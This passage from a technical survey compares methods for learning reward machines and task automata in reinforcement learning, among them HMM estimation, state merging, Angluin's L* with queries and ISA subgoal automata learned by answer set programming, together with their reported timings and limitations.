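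However, the simplest trigger may not be the right one. If the successful walk crossed some ordinary cell that the failed walk missed, stepping onto that cell explains the rewards just as well as picking up coffee. Hyde and Santos saw very uneven performance in the first 20,000 episodes, which they attribute to wrong patterns of this kind. The agent soon refuted these patterns because the policies they produced were so poor.

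To save time, their experiments also forbid the machine from returning to a state it has left. This suits tasks that end, but a patrol that repeats forever would need new states for every lap. The averages over ten runs on four office tasks were:

| Task | Machine states learned | Stored traces | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | 2 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Mail to office | 2 | 8 | 0.6 s |
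| Coffee and mail to office | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 s |
| Patrol of A, B, C and D | 4 | 44 | 12,000 s |

The agent performed optimally on all four tasks, but going from two states to four raised the solving time from under a second to more than three hours. The third row shows 3.2 because the agent did not always explore enough. It may collect coffee and mail in either order, but in some runs it settled on one order and never learned the other. In the first task, the shortest route to the office passed the coffee, so an agent without memory looked optimal and rarely met a conflict. Hyde and Santos had to double the rate of random actions until the first conflict appeared.

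They also measured how much intermediate rewards help. In a small kitchen environment, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, and at each stage it receives a reward that depends on how long it cooked. Finding the machine took 4.4 seconds on average. When the agent received the same total reward only on leaving, the search took 1,103 seconds and almost four times as many traces. With a washing step added, the search took 154 seconds with staged rewards, but with a single final reward it produced no stable solution in 100,000 seconds. Intermediate rewards show which stage the machine is in, so tasks that give a reward only at the end are the hardest for this method.

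### Estimating a hidden Markov model

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact search with a statistical model, the hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and produces observations that depend on the state. Here the hidden state combines the environment state and the task-automaton state. The agent observes the environment state and whether it has received the reward, but not its progress through the task.

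The learner first estimates how the environment's state changes under random actions. It then makes several copies of the environment, one for each assumed stage of the task, and gives every jump between copies a small probability. The Baum–Welch algorithm refines these probabilities by estimating from the data how often each hidden transition occurred, recomputing the probabilities from those estimates, and repeating until they converge. In the office, the result should be two copies of the building, with the coffee cell leading from one to the other. The user has to guess the number of stages, but guessing too high only produces duplicates that are easy to spot.

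Abate and colleagues extract the automaton by merging the targets of all moves that have the same label and start from the same pair, since these must lead to the same automaton state. They repeat this until nothing changes. This takes at most cubic time in the number of pairs, whereas the standard method for making an automaton deterministic can take exponential time. On a 5 by 5 grid with a five-state automaton, the extraction took 0.43 seconds, so nearly all the running time is spent on Baum–Welch.

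A last step tries to remove events that the agent meets only because of the layout, such as a carpet it cannot avoid on the way to the stairs. For each label, the learner assumes that the label has no effect, merges the automaton states it connects, and keeps the merged automaton if it still gives the correct output for every observed sequence. This again favors simplicity, and it can lead to mistakes, such as discarding the coffee in the office whose only entrance leads past the coffee machine. Abate and colleagues prove that in general nobody can verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment and of how the pairs behave.

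They compared their method with a SAT-based learner that follows a 1972 algorithm by Biermann and Feldman. It failed to find a five-state automaton on a 3 by 3 grid within 150,000 seconds. With four states, it was slower on a 3 by 3 grid than their method was on a 4 by 4 grid. They also tried five other published programs on their smallest problem, and none learned the automaton.

### Larger problems

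More recent timings favour state merging. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapt RPNI to deterministic environments that the agent sees only in part. They learn one machine that predicts rewards and another, called a transition machine, that predicts the next observation. On tasks with three, four and five stages, the inference times were:

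| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Hyde and Santos | Abate and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The three methods solve slightly different problems. Hyde and Santos designed theirs to work without labels, and Abate and colleagues also estimate the environment's transition probabilities. State merging is given the labels and doesn't estimate those probabilities. Even so, a thousandfold difference on a 4 by 4 grid is too large to ignore.

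Wu and colleagues then tested their full method on a random 25 by 25 grid. From 1,000 traces averaging 225 steps, it found a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine in 412 seconds, and a Q-learning agent using both converged to an optimal policy. Much of the speed came from specifying in advance that some labels, such as the empty one, never change the machine's state. Without that information, the run had not finished after two days, and the transition machine had grown past 250 states.

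Another of their tests shows how much larger than necessary the learned machine can be. They normally give the reward learner the transition machine's state as an extra observation. When they withheld it, the reward machine had 218 states with 1,000 traces but only 15 with 10,000. An exact learner should show the opposite trend, because extra traces only add constraints. The likely cause is the same as in the colouring example, where too little data allows a wrong merge and later states then can't be merged with any existing one. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the smallest correct machine if the sample covers every state and transition and contains direct evidence against every wrong merge. They note that less evidence is often enough, but list the need for high-quality traces among the method's main limitations.

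## Learning by queries and counterexamples

State merging makes a bad merge when the sample lacks the trace that would have blocked it. A learner that can choose what to try could collect that trace. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that two kinds of question are enough to identify any deterministic finite automaton exactly. The number of questions her algorithm, L*, needs is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

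### The observation table

L* assumes a teacher who knows the machine and a learner who knows only the labels. In a membership query, the learner submits a sequence and the teacher says whether the automaton accepts it. For a reward machine, the teacher returns the rewards for the sequence, so "output query" is a better name. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis for the whole machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. *Inferring Mealy Machines* (Shahbaz and Groz, 2009) improves an earlier version of L* for machines with outputs, which include simple reward machines.

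The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a label sequence s and each column for a continuation e. The entry is the reward on the last label when the machine reads s and then e. The upper part of the table holds a set S of sequences that represent states, starting with the empty sequence ε. The lower part holds every one-label extension of the sequences in S. The table starts with one column for each label.

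Two sequences that lead to the same state always have equal rows, so different rows prove different states. The learner can build a machine once the table has two properties:

- The table is *closed* if every lower row equals some upper row. If one does not, a transition leads to a state that S does not yet represent, and the learner moves that row up.
- The table is *consistent* if any two upper sequences with equal rows still have equal rows after the same label extends both. If they do not, the two sequences lead to different states, and the learner adds a column that separates them.

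The machine then has one state for each distinct upper row. From the state for s, label ℓ leads to the state whose row matches that of sℓ, and the reward is the entry in column ℓ of the row for s.

### The coffee task as a table

Take the coffee task with labels c and o, leaving out empty labels and decorations. The first delivery pays 1, the episode continues, and nothing pays afterwards. With S = {ε}, the row for c differs from the row for ε, because o pays 1 after coffee. The learner moves c into the upper part, which gives this table:

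| Part | Sequence | then c | then o |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| upper | c | 0 | 1 |
| lower | o | 0 | 0 |
| lower | cc | 0 | 1 |
| lower | co | 0 | 0 |

Six episodes fill all ten entries, since each episode also shows the rewards for shorter sequences. The table is closed and consistent, with two states, start and carrying. The row for co is the same as the row for ε because one more label cannot distinguish a finished task from one that has not begun. The hypothesis therefore returns to start after a delivery and predicts rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 for the sequence coco. The true rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, so this trace is a counterexample.

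Angluin's repair adds every prefix of the counterexample to S, which becomes {ε, c, co, coc, coco}. The table is now inconsistent. The rows for ε and co are equal, but adding c to each gives c and coc, and o pays 1 after the first and 0 after the second. The learner therefore adds the continuation "c, o" as a column:

| Sequences | then c | then o | then c, o | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, o | 0 | 0 | 1 | start |
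| c, cc | 0 | 1 | 1 | carrying |
| co and all its extensions in the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | finished |

The new table is closed and consistent, and the machine it describes is correct, but its 11 rows and 33 entries are more than the learner needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a repair that adds fewer entries. It replaces longer and longer prefixes of the counterexample with the sequence that represents the hypothesis's state at that point, and looks for the place where the answer changes. In coco, replacing the first co with ε leaves co, whose last reward is 1 instead of 0. The hypothesis is therefore wrong to treat co like ε, and the remaining "c, o" is the column that separates them. Adding only the row co and the column "c, o" gives a table with 21 entries.

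### How many queries L* needs

Let k be the number of labels, n the number of states in the smallest correct machine, and m the length of the longest counterexample. The table can never have more than n distinct rows. Every counterexample forces at least one new distinct row, so the teacher returns at most n − 1 of them. With Angluin's repair, S grows to at most n + m(n − 1) sequences and the columns to at most k + n − 1, so the table has at most

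(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · (k + n − 1)

entries. For the coffee table this bound is 132. Searching the counterexample by repeated halving takes about log m queries, and Kruger, in *How to handle long counterexamples*, gives the worst case for the best algorithms of the last thirty years as O(kn² + n log m).

This does not contradict the hardness results for passive inference, which depend on samples whose gaps make the search for a machine hard. L* fills those gaps by querying the teacher. Building the machine from a complete table takes little computation, so the difficulty shifts from finding the machine to answering the queries.

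### Producing a requested sequence

In reinforcement learning there is no teacher, so the agent has to get its answers from the environment. Queries are easier to answer in other uses of L*. Van Heerdt, in *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines*, mentions learned models of biometric passports and bank cards, and notes that queries to a physical system often take a long time. Still, a tester can send a bank card any input at any moment. An agent can only choose actions, and the labels depend on where those actions take it. To answer the query oo, it must visit the office twice without crossing the coffee cell.

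If empty labels counted as ordinary symbols, the query co would require an office right next to a coffee machine. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, avoid this by specifying that the empty label never changes the machine's state and always gives a fixed default reward. The agent can then take any number of steps with empty labels between c and o.

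Gaon and Brafman use the most direct approach. They learn a DFA that accepts the histories that earn a reward. Its symbols are environment states that also record the last action. The agent performs the queried actions one by one. If the environment deviates from the queried sequence, the agent explores for the rest of the episode and tries again in the next. This can take many attempts when actions are unreliable. In one of their environments, a move goes as intended 60% of the time, so a given series of ten moves succeeds about once in 165 attempts.

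An agent that knows the environment's transition probabilities can do better. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) gives the agent these probabilities and leaves only the reward unknown. Its program plans a way to the first requested label, then to the second, and so on, by simulating many possible continuations of each action. The online version by Rens and colleagues plans for the whole sequence at once. It pairs each environment state with the number of requested labels produced so far, then uses a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities and best strategies, to find the strategy with the fewest expected steps. The agent can reset the environment whenever it goes wrong, and resets count as steps. If one attempt succeeds with probability α, then n attempts produce the sequence at least once with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

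*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces AFRAI-RL, a method that does not assume a map. It turns each query into a separate small reward machine, a chain that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the next requested label. Q-learning on this chain trains the agent to produce the requested sequence, using a value function separate from the one for the actual task.

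One successful episode answers a query only if the same labels always earn the same rewards. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drops this assumption and adapts L* to random rewards.

### Queries that have no answer

Some requested sequences cannot occur. Rens and Raskin argue that the learner may then enter any reward, because the agent will never need it. The choice doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but the invented reward still enters the table and can create extra states. For example, if the learner marks every impossible sequence as rejected, the target automaton accepts only sequences that are possible in the building, so it must track the building as well as the task. Tracking the building alone can take exponentially many states, as the previous section explained.

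The agent also cannot easily tell an impossible sequence from a rare one. Gaon and Brafman mark a query as negative after a fixed number of failed attempts. They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying and that every step of a query has a positive chance of success, so it doesn't cover the cut-off or impossible queries. AFRAI-RL abandons a query after 500 episodes but keeps a list of the abandoned queries. If one of those sequences turns up later, it corrects the answer and rebuilds part of the table.

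### Finding a counterexample

Instead of asking an equivalence query, the agent in all these methods acts on its hypothesis until it receives a reward that the hypothesis did not predict. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random examples, and the earlier bound for randomly drawn traces shows what guarantee such a substitute can give. If many episodes pass without a wrong prediction, the agent has some evidence that its hypothesis is correct for its current behaviour, but very little about routes it never takes.

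This is the problem of omitted rewards from the first section, and Rens and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A domain expert supplies an average reward per step that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy under the hypothesis has a lower predicted average, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually learns a hypothesis whose predicted average is at least the expert's value. Whenever the agent acts on a hypothesis, it then either receives the predicted average or finds a counterexample. The guarantee requires the expert's value to be achievable, because the agent never stops looking for counterexamples if the value is too high. If it is too low, the agent may settle for a poor policy.

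Membership queries do not help much in finding the first reward. If a task gives a reward only after the agent has visited A, B, C and D in that order, every entry in the first table is 0. The table is therefore closed and consistent, and the hypothesis is a single state that never gives a reward. Nothing in L* leads to the query ABCD, so the agent has to find the sequence by exploring. Its prefixes enter the table only then, and they reveal the stages of the task. The coffee task was easier because its reward arrives on the second label, which the first few queries cover.

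More generally, suppose a machine gives a reward only after one particular sequence of n − 1 labels. There are kⁿ⁻¹ candidate sequences, and a query of that length tests just one. The polynomial bound still holds because the teacher gives the right sequence as a counterexample. Counterexamples alone are not enough either. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* recounts a proof that no learner can identify every regular language in polynomial time using only equivalence queries. JIRP is in roughly that position, since it learns from experience that contradicts its hypothesis and makes no queries in between.

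### What the queries cost in practice

Gaon and Brafman ran the clearest comparison of queries that take the agent few steps to answer and queries that take many. They combined two reinforcement learning algorithms with L* and with EDSM, a state-merging method that prioritizes the merges with the most evidence. Their first environment was a row of slot machines, where the agent earned a reward, for example, by playing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. The agent can play any sequence of arms, so answering a query takes no more steps than the query contains. L* did much better here than EDSM, which often produced automata that were too large or wrong.

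The second environment was a 5 by 5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to put in a basket. Moves went astray 40% of the time, and picking, cleaning and putting down failed just as often. The agent could earn one reward by picking a fruit after cleaning both stains.

For this reward, L* made no significant progress in 25 million steps when Gaon and Brafman combined it with R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and assumes the best about actions it has not tried. R-max without an automaton also failed, while EDSM with R-max reached a good policy. Gaon and Brafman attribute the failure of L* to the scarcity of the traces it requested. The resulting wrong answers produced a large automaton fitted to that particular map, as one would expect from marking unproduced sequences as negative. When the reward was for picking a fruit immediately after two moves to the right,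 a short, easily produced pattern, L* converged within about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck.

In Rens and Raskin's first experiments, the agent has to find a treasure map, buy equipment or hire a guide, fetch the treasure and sell it. It learned the correct machine in every trial, but the experiments counted only the 2,000 actions after learning, not those used for queries. In the trials that focused on learning, the agent made between 244 and 341 attempts at queries on average and spent seven to eight minutes on them.

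The online version does count those steps. The averages in its three environments were:

| Environment | Membership queries | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure map | 835 | 509 |
| Office robot delivering mail and doughnuts | 6,060 | 152 |
| 5 by 5 grid with two events | 850 | 248 |

The method clearly outperformed a neural network trained by Q-learning. However, that network had no map and received counts of past events but not their order, so the comparison is weak evidence about L* itself. The reported counterexample counts also seem too high, since L* should need fewer counterexamples than the machine has states, and these machines are small. The counts may include repeats of the same mistake, but Rens and colleagues do not explain them.

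AFRAI-RL is the most relevant test, because its agent has no map and one of its rivals is JIRP with the SAT solver. Xu and colleagues used the office and the Minecraft-like grid, with ten runs per task:

| Task | Labels to visit in order | AFRAI-RL converged after | JIRP with SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 4 | 0.2 million steps | not within 1 million |
| Office 2 | 3, then repeat | 1.8 million | not within 2 million |
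| Office 3 | 6 | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Hammer | 5 | 0.19 million | not within 0.4 million |
| Spear | 5 | 0.17 million | not within 0.25 million |

Two other baselines, an existing reward machine learner and a neural policy that sees past states, did not converge on any task. Xu and colleagues claim that AFRAI-RL is at worst 88.8% faster than any baseline. But on the third office task, 4.0 million is about 89% *of* 4.5 million, so the saving is about 11%.

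The comparison also omits JIRP with state merging. In the earlier JIRP experiments, that version converged within 150,000 steps on office tasks. One of these tasks had the same pattern as Office 1 (a first place, a second, the first again and then a third). Episode lengths differed between the two papers, so this doesn't show that JIRP is faster, but it makes the advantage of asking questions look less certain.

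Xu and colleagues also don't say how many steps went into queries. An abandoned query takes 500 episodes, which in Office 1 is 100,000 steps, half of the total before convergence. Either very few queries reached that limit or the reported totals don't include all the query steps.

On this evidence, active learning avoids the computational hardness of passive inference when the agent can produce labels at will, as with the slot machines. With a map, the agent can at least plan its queries. Without one, active learning may reduce computation only by requiring more environment steps. Wu and colleagues consider passive learning more useful in practice because it also works where interaction is limited. Queries are also easier to answer when they go to someone who already knows the task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) takes this approach,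 querying an expert's policy on selected extensions of a trajectory.

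## Learning subgoal automata by logic programming

Most of the learners described so far treat each label as a separate symbol. A machine learned this way can have a transition for {coffee} but none for {coffee, mail}, although mail is irrelevant to the coffee task. A subgoal automaton avoids this by putting logical formulas on its transitions. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues presented ISA, a method for learning such automata, in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Most of the results below come from their longer paper, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

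### Formulas on the edges

A subgoal automaton has an initial state, an accepting state for success, a rejecting state for irrecoverable failure, and usually some intermediate states. The accepting and rejecting states have no outgoing edges. Each edge has a formula, which is a conjunction of propositions, some of which may be negated. A label satisfies the formula if it contains all the plain propositions and none of the negated ones. If a label satisfies no formula on the edges leaving the current state, the automaton stays in that state.

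With the state names used earlier, the coffee automaton in the 2020 paper has these edges, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

| From | To | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| start | carrying | coffee ∧ ¬office |
| start | delivered | coffee ∧ office |
| start | broken | decoration ∧ ¬coffee |
| carrying | delivered | office |
| carrying | broken | decoration ∧ ¬office |

The second edge is there because the experiments used randomly generated buildings, some of which had a coffee machine in the office. With one transition per label, start and carrying would together need 2 × 256 = 512 transitions instead of the five edges used here.

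The formulas also cover labels that never occur. For example, on the label {coffee, decoration}, this automaton moves from start to carrying, whereas the hand-drawn machine in the first section moves to broken. No building had a decoration in the same cell as anything else, so no trace could show which is right.

A subgoal automaton is a special case of a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise. It therefore suits tasks that end in success or failure, but not tasks with intermediate rewards or tasks that go on forever.

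### Traces as examples for a logic program

ISA represents the automaton as a program in answer set programming, a language for stating problems as logical rules. A rule "head :- body" makes the head true whenever the body is true, and "not a" holds when the program cannot derive a. A constraint is a rule without a head, and its body must not be true. A program's solutions, called answer sets, are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain only statements the rules support.

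Inductive logic programming looks for the rules themselves. ISA uses a system called ILASP, which takes some background rules, a list of candidate rules and a set of examples, and returns a smallest selection of candidates that accounts for every example. Each trace is one example, and its outcome determines what the program must derive:

- For a goal trace, it must derive "accept" and not "reject".
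- For a dead-end trace, it must derive "reject" and not "accept".
- For an incomplete trace, which stops before the task has ended, it must derive neither.

The background rules describe how any subgoal automaton processes a trace. The automaton starts in the initial state at step 0, follows an edge when the current label satisfies that edge's formula, and otherwise stays in its current state. The program derives "accept" if the automaton is in the accepting state after the last label, and "reject" if it is in the rejecting state. ILASP therefore only has to find the edges. Parac and colleagues extend this encoding to noisy labels by giving each example a penalty, which the learner incurs if it leaves the example unexplained.

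### One edge and two traces

The edge from start to carrying becomes one fact and two rules:

```
ed(start, carrying, 1).
fails(start, carrying, 1, T) :- not obs(coffee, T), step(T).
fails(start, carrying, 1, T) :- obs(office, T), step(T).
```

Here 1 is the number of the edge, T is a step, and obs(coffee, T) means that the label at step T contains coffee. Each rule gives one way in which coffee ∧ ¬office can fail, and a background rule lets the automaton take the edge whenever neither rule applies. The conditions are written this way because ILASP requires a maximum rule length to be set in advance, and giving each failure its own short rule allows a formula of any length.

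A goal trace with the labels {coffee}, {office} has the facts obs(coffee, 0), obs(office, 1), step(0), step(1) and last(1). Neither "fails" rule applies at step 0, so the automaton moves to carrying. The next edge has the formula "office", so the automaton moves to delivered at step 1, and the program derives "accept". An incomplete trace with the single label {office} has the facts obs(office, 0), step(0) and last(0). Both "fails" rules apply, so the automaton stays in start, and the program correctly derives neither outcome.

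ILASP could fit these two traces without the carrying state, because a single edge from start to delivered with the formula "coffee" accepts the first trace and not the second. But the next time the agent picks up coffee, this automaton enters its accepting state while the episode is still going. ISA then ends the episode, stores {coffee} as another incomplete trace, and calls ILASP again. Now neither {coffee} nor {office} may lead straight to acceptance, so the automaton needs an intermediate state. ISA adds one, and ILASP finds an edge from start to carrying on "coffee" and another from carrying to delivered on "office". The condition ¬office appears only after the agent has come across a coffee machine in the office.

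Once it has a goal trace, ISA calls the learner after every counterexample, whereas JIRP collects counterexamples in batches. ISA waits for the first goal trace because, in tasks with many dead ends, the learner would otherwise keep revising the paths to rejection. If the candidate rules can express the true automaton, the number of revisions is finite for the same reason as in JIRP.

### Limiting the search

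Each possible edge has one candidate fact for its existence and two candidate "fails" rules per proposition. The coffee task has eight propositions, so each edge has 1 + 2 × 8 = 17 candidates. Edges can lead from two states to three others each, which makes six possible edges and 102 candidates in total. ILASP can select any subset of them. An extra proposition doubles the number of possible labels but adds only two candidates per edge, so a large vocabulary is less of a problem here than for a table of labels.

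The user also sets a limit κ on the number of edges from one state to another, and ISA guarantees the fewest states only for that κ. All the main experiments used κ = 1. If either coffee or mail would satisfy the person in the office, an automaton with κ = 1 needs a separate intermediate state for each, while with κ = 2 two edges can lead from the start to the same intermediate state.

Further constraints rule out unusable or redundant automata. If two edges lead from one state to different states, some proposition must appear unnegated on one and negated on the other, so that no label satisfies both formulas. This is why the coffee automaton has decoration ∧ ¬coffee instead of just decoration.

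The solver could also waste time on automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. The largest automaton in the experiments has six intermediate states, which can be numbered in 6! = 720 ways. The 2019 version required every trace to visit states in increasing order. This rule does not determine the order of two states on different branches, such as "has coffee" and "has mail" in a task that needs both in either order. The 2020 version numbers the states in the order a breadth-first search from the initial state reaches them, with a fixed ordering of formulas to break ties. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that each automaton then has exactly one valid numbering.

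### Options and reward shaping

The agent can run QRM on the learned automaton, or it can treat each edge as a subgoal. In the second approach, each formula has an *option*, a sub-policy that the agent follows until a stopping condition is met. The option for "office" is rewarded for reaching a label that satisfies "office", and it stops when the automaton changes state or the episode ends. A higher-level policy learns which edge to pursue from each automaton state. As with the hierarchical methods in the first section, the resulting policy can be suboptimal.

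Options have an advantage over QRM when ISA replaces the automaton. The agent stores options by formula, so an option remains useful as long as its formula appears in the new automaton. For a new formula, the agent copies the values from the stored option whose formula shares the most plain propositions with it. Only the higher-level policy has to be learned from scratch. QRM loses all its value functions, because each is trained to reach the final goal and may lead the agent to different edges from different cells. In one coffee run, ISA learned a new automaton at around episode 300, and the agent with options recovered sooner than the one with QRM.

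Reward shaping gives the QRM agent extra rewards for progress through the automaton. When the automaton moves from u to u′, the agent receives an additional

F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, accepting state)

Here |U| is the number of states and d is a distance in edges. In the coffee automaton, with γ = 0.99 and d as the longest path without repeated states, Φ is 2 at start, 3 at carrying and 4 at delivered. Picking up coffee then earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If d is the shortest path, the direct edge from start to delivered raises Φ(start) to 3, and picking up coffee earns −0.03, so the agent is penalized for taking the only available route whenever the coffee and the office are in different cells. The longest-path version learned faster in the office tasks with more than one route to acceptance.

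Furelos-Blanco and colleagues rely on a theorem that shaping of this form does not change which policies are optimal. The theorem requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode ends, but their Φ does not meet this condition. This probably did no harm in their office environment, where moves are deterministic. If moves could slip, the very large penalty that their formula gives for entering the rejecting state could make the agent put avoiding decorations ahead of almost everything else.

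Shaping also helped the automaton learner in the office. The agent found counterexamples earlier, so the learner revised the automaton less often late in training. In a continuous environment where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, shaping made almost no difference.

### Learning times

The office experiments used 50 random buildings, and the agent ran one episode in each in turn. The second set of tasks took place on 100 random 39 by 39 grids, where the agent had to collect materials and use tools in the right order. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes, with at most 250 steps per episode and a two-hour limit on each call to ILASP. The runs shown here used options with extra penalties for dead ends and wasted steps:

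| Task | Automaton states | Examples | Total learning time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Coffee and mail to office | 6 | 29.0 | 18.9 s | 0 |
| Visit A, B, C and D | 6 | 54.9 | 163 s | 0 |
| Make a plank | 3 | 4.4 | 0.2 s | 0 |
| Get gold | 6 | 30.6 | 60.7 s | 0 |
| Make a bed | 7 | 37.1 | 2,140 s | 5 |
| Make an axe | 7 | 46.6 | 2,990 s | 4 |
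| Get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 6,179 s | 9 |

The averages leave out the runs that timed out, so the last three learning times are too low. Going from six states to eight raised the time at least a hundredfold and made almost half of the runs fail. When the learner finished in time, the agent usually did about as well as one with a hand-written automaton.

The number of goal traces among the examples was close to the number of routes to acceptance. The coffee task has two routes and needed 2.4 goal traces on average, while the task of visiting A to D has one route and needed 1.6. Most of the other examples were incomplete traces, which rule out wrong explanations of the successes.

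These times depend heavily on two restrictions. The first is trace compression, which deletes empty labels and immediate repetitions. The second is a ban on cycles, so that the automaton can never return to a state it has left. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues switched off each in turn, and also tried giving the learner only the propositions that matter for the task:

| Task | Both restrictions | Without compression | With cycles allowed | Relevant propositions only |
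|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Coffee and mail to office | 18.9 s | 9,315 s | 775 s | 1.5 s |
| Visit A, B, C and D | 163 s | all runs timed out | 1,962 s | 9.2 s |

Compression shortened the average example in the coffee-and-mail task from 78 labels to 4. But it makes some tasks impossible to learn, such as one that requires seeing the same label twice in a row.

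The ban on cycles also excludes some tasks. In one variant, the agent drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration, so the automaton has to return to an earlier state. With cycles allowed, ISA learned an automaton for this task in 0.6 seconds, and for a version that added mail delivery in 312 seconds. More than half of the runs on the mail version timed out or produced no automaton when cycles were banned.

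The last column shows that irrelevant propositions make learning harder. The 2019 experiments also found this. Leaving those propositions out reduced learning time by 92% and the number of examples by 46% for coffee and mail. However, someone has to know in advance which propositions matter, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out.

### Formulas compared with explicit labels

Xu and colleagues also draw their reward machines with formulas on the edges, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues checked with them and report that the formulas only simplify the drawings and that JIRP learns one transition per label. When the label {coffee, mail} first appears, an ISA automaton with the formula "coffee" handles it correctly, whereas JIRP with state merging sends any transition it has never seen to its sink state.

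Formulas may also reduce the number of traces needed. The characteristic sample in the second section used 54 traces to determine every transition of a three-state office machine, while ISA settled on an automaton after 8.7 examples on average. The two counts are not directly comparable, since only the 54 traces guarantee the right answer.

ISA fills in the missing transitions by preferring short programs, which can produce an incorrect automaton. In one set of ten buildings, coffee and the office never shared a cell, so no example required a direct edge from the initial state to the goal state. An automaton with only "coffee" on its first edge would respond to the label {coffee, office} by moving to the "carrying coffee" state, although the delivery is already complete. The larger sets of buildings included this label, and ISA learned the direct edge.

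Using many buildings also reduces the risk from a building whose only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, a case that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues illustrate. More buildings would not help if the vocabulary contained a proposition for "the task is complete". The smallest automaton would then have a single edge labelled with that proposition, and no real trace could contradict it. ILASP can also learn from examples of what must not happen, but the agent would first have to know which traces are impossible.

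Formulas help little when labels are simple. In the materials-and-tools tasks, every cell holds at most one item, so no label contains two propositions. The search for formulas still timed out on the larger automata.

### Hierarchies and first-order formulas

ISA learns small automata in well under a second, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggested building large automata from small ones that call each other. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) develops this idea. These calls can reduce the number of states needed. For example, suppose a three-state machine fetches one coffee and delivers it, a second three-state machine calls the first twice, a third calls the second twice, and so on. Ten such machines have 30 states in total and describe a task of 512 deliveries. A single machine would need 1,025 states because it has to count every pickup and delivery.

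Calls also make traces harder to process, because a called machine can start reading partway through a trace. The answer-set encoding for hierarchies therefore includes statements that a machine that started at step t₁ has reached its rejecting state by step t₂. A trace of 4 labels has 10 such pairs of steps and a trace of 78 labels has 3,081, so long traces are likely to be even harder to process than in ISA.

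Propositional formulas are also limited because they can only name particular events. If the vocabulary has a separate proposition for each of ten coffee machines, "the agent is at some coffee machine" takes ten edges, so κ = 1 is not enough. A single first-order formula can express this as "there is an x such that x is a coffee machine and the agent is at x", and the same formula works in a building with twenty machines. *FORM* (2025) generalizes reward machines to first-order logic and learns them within Learning from Answer Sets, the framework that ILASP implements. The labelling function must then also return which objects are present and what kind each one is.

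## Learned machines as memory when the agent cannot see the whole state

Most methods described so far assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment, so the machine only has to track what matters for the reward. An agent that sees only the room it is in also has to remember what it found in the others. A learned machine can serve as this memory, but it has to do more than reproduce the rewards, as the cookie example in the first section showed.

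### Partial observability and the cookie domain

The usual model here is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a tuple ⟨S, O, A, r, p, ω, γ⟩. It adds a finite set O of observations and a function ω to an MDP. After each step, the agent receives an observation o with probability ω(o | s) and never sees the state s. The labelling function must therefore use observations, so the label of a step is L(o, a, o′).

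The best action may now depend on the whole history. An agent that knew p and ω could condense that history into a belief state b, which gives each environment state a probability. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The beliefs themselves form an MDP, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the POMDP. A reinforcement learning agent does not know p and ω, so it needs some other memory. The common choice is a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal vector from one step to the next.

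In the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a hallway connects an orange, a blue and a green room. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then go back and press the button again. If it presses the button before eating, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. The domain has seven propositions, one for each of the three rooms and one each for the hallway, a cookie in the current room, having just pressed the button and having just eaten a cookie.

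This is hard because the hallway looks the same before and after the button press, and whether or not the agent has just found the blue room empty. The correct direction to walk depends on both.

### Three machines with the same rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines for this domain. All three give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise.

The naive machine has one state and is the useless memory described in the first section. JIRP with an exact solver would return this machine because it is the smallest consistent one.

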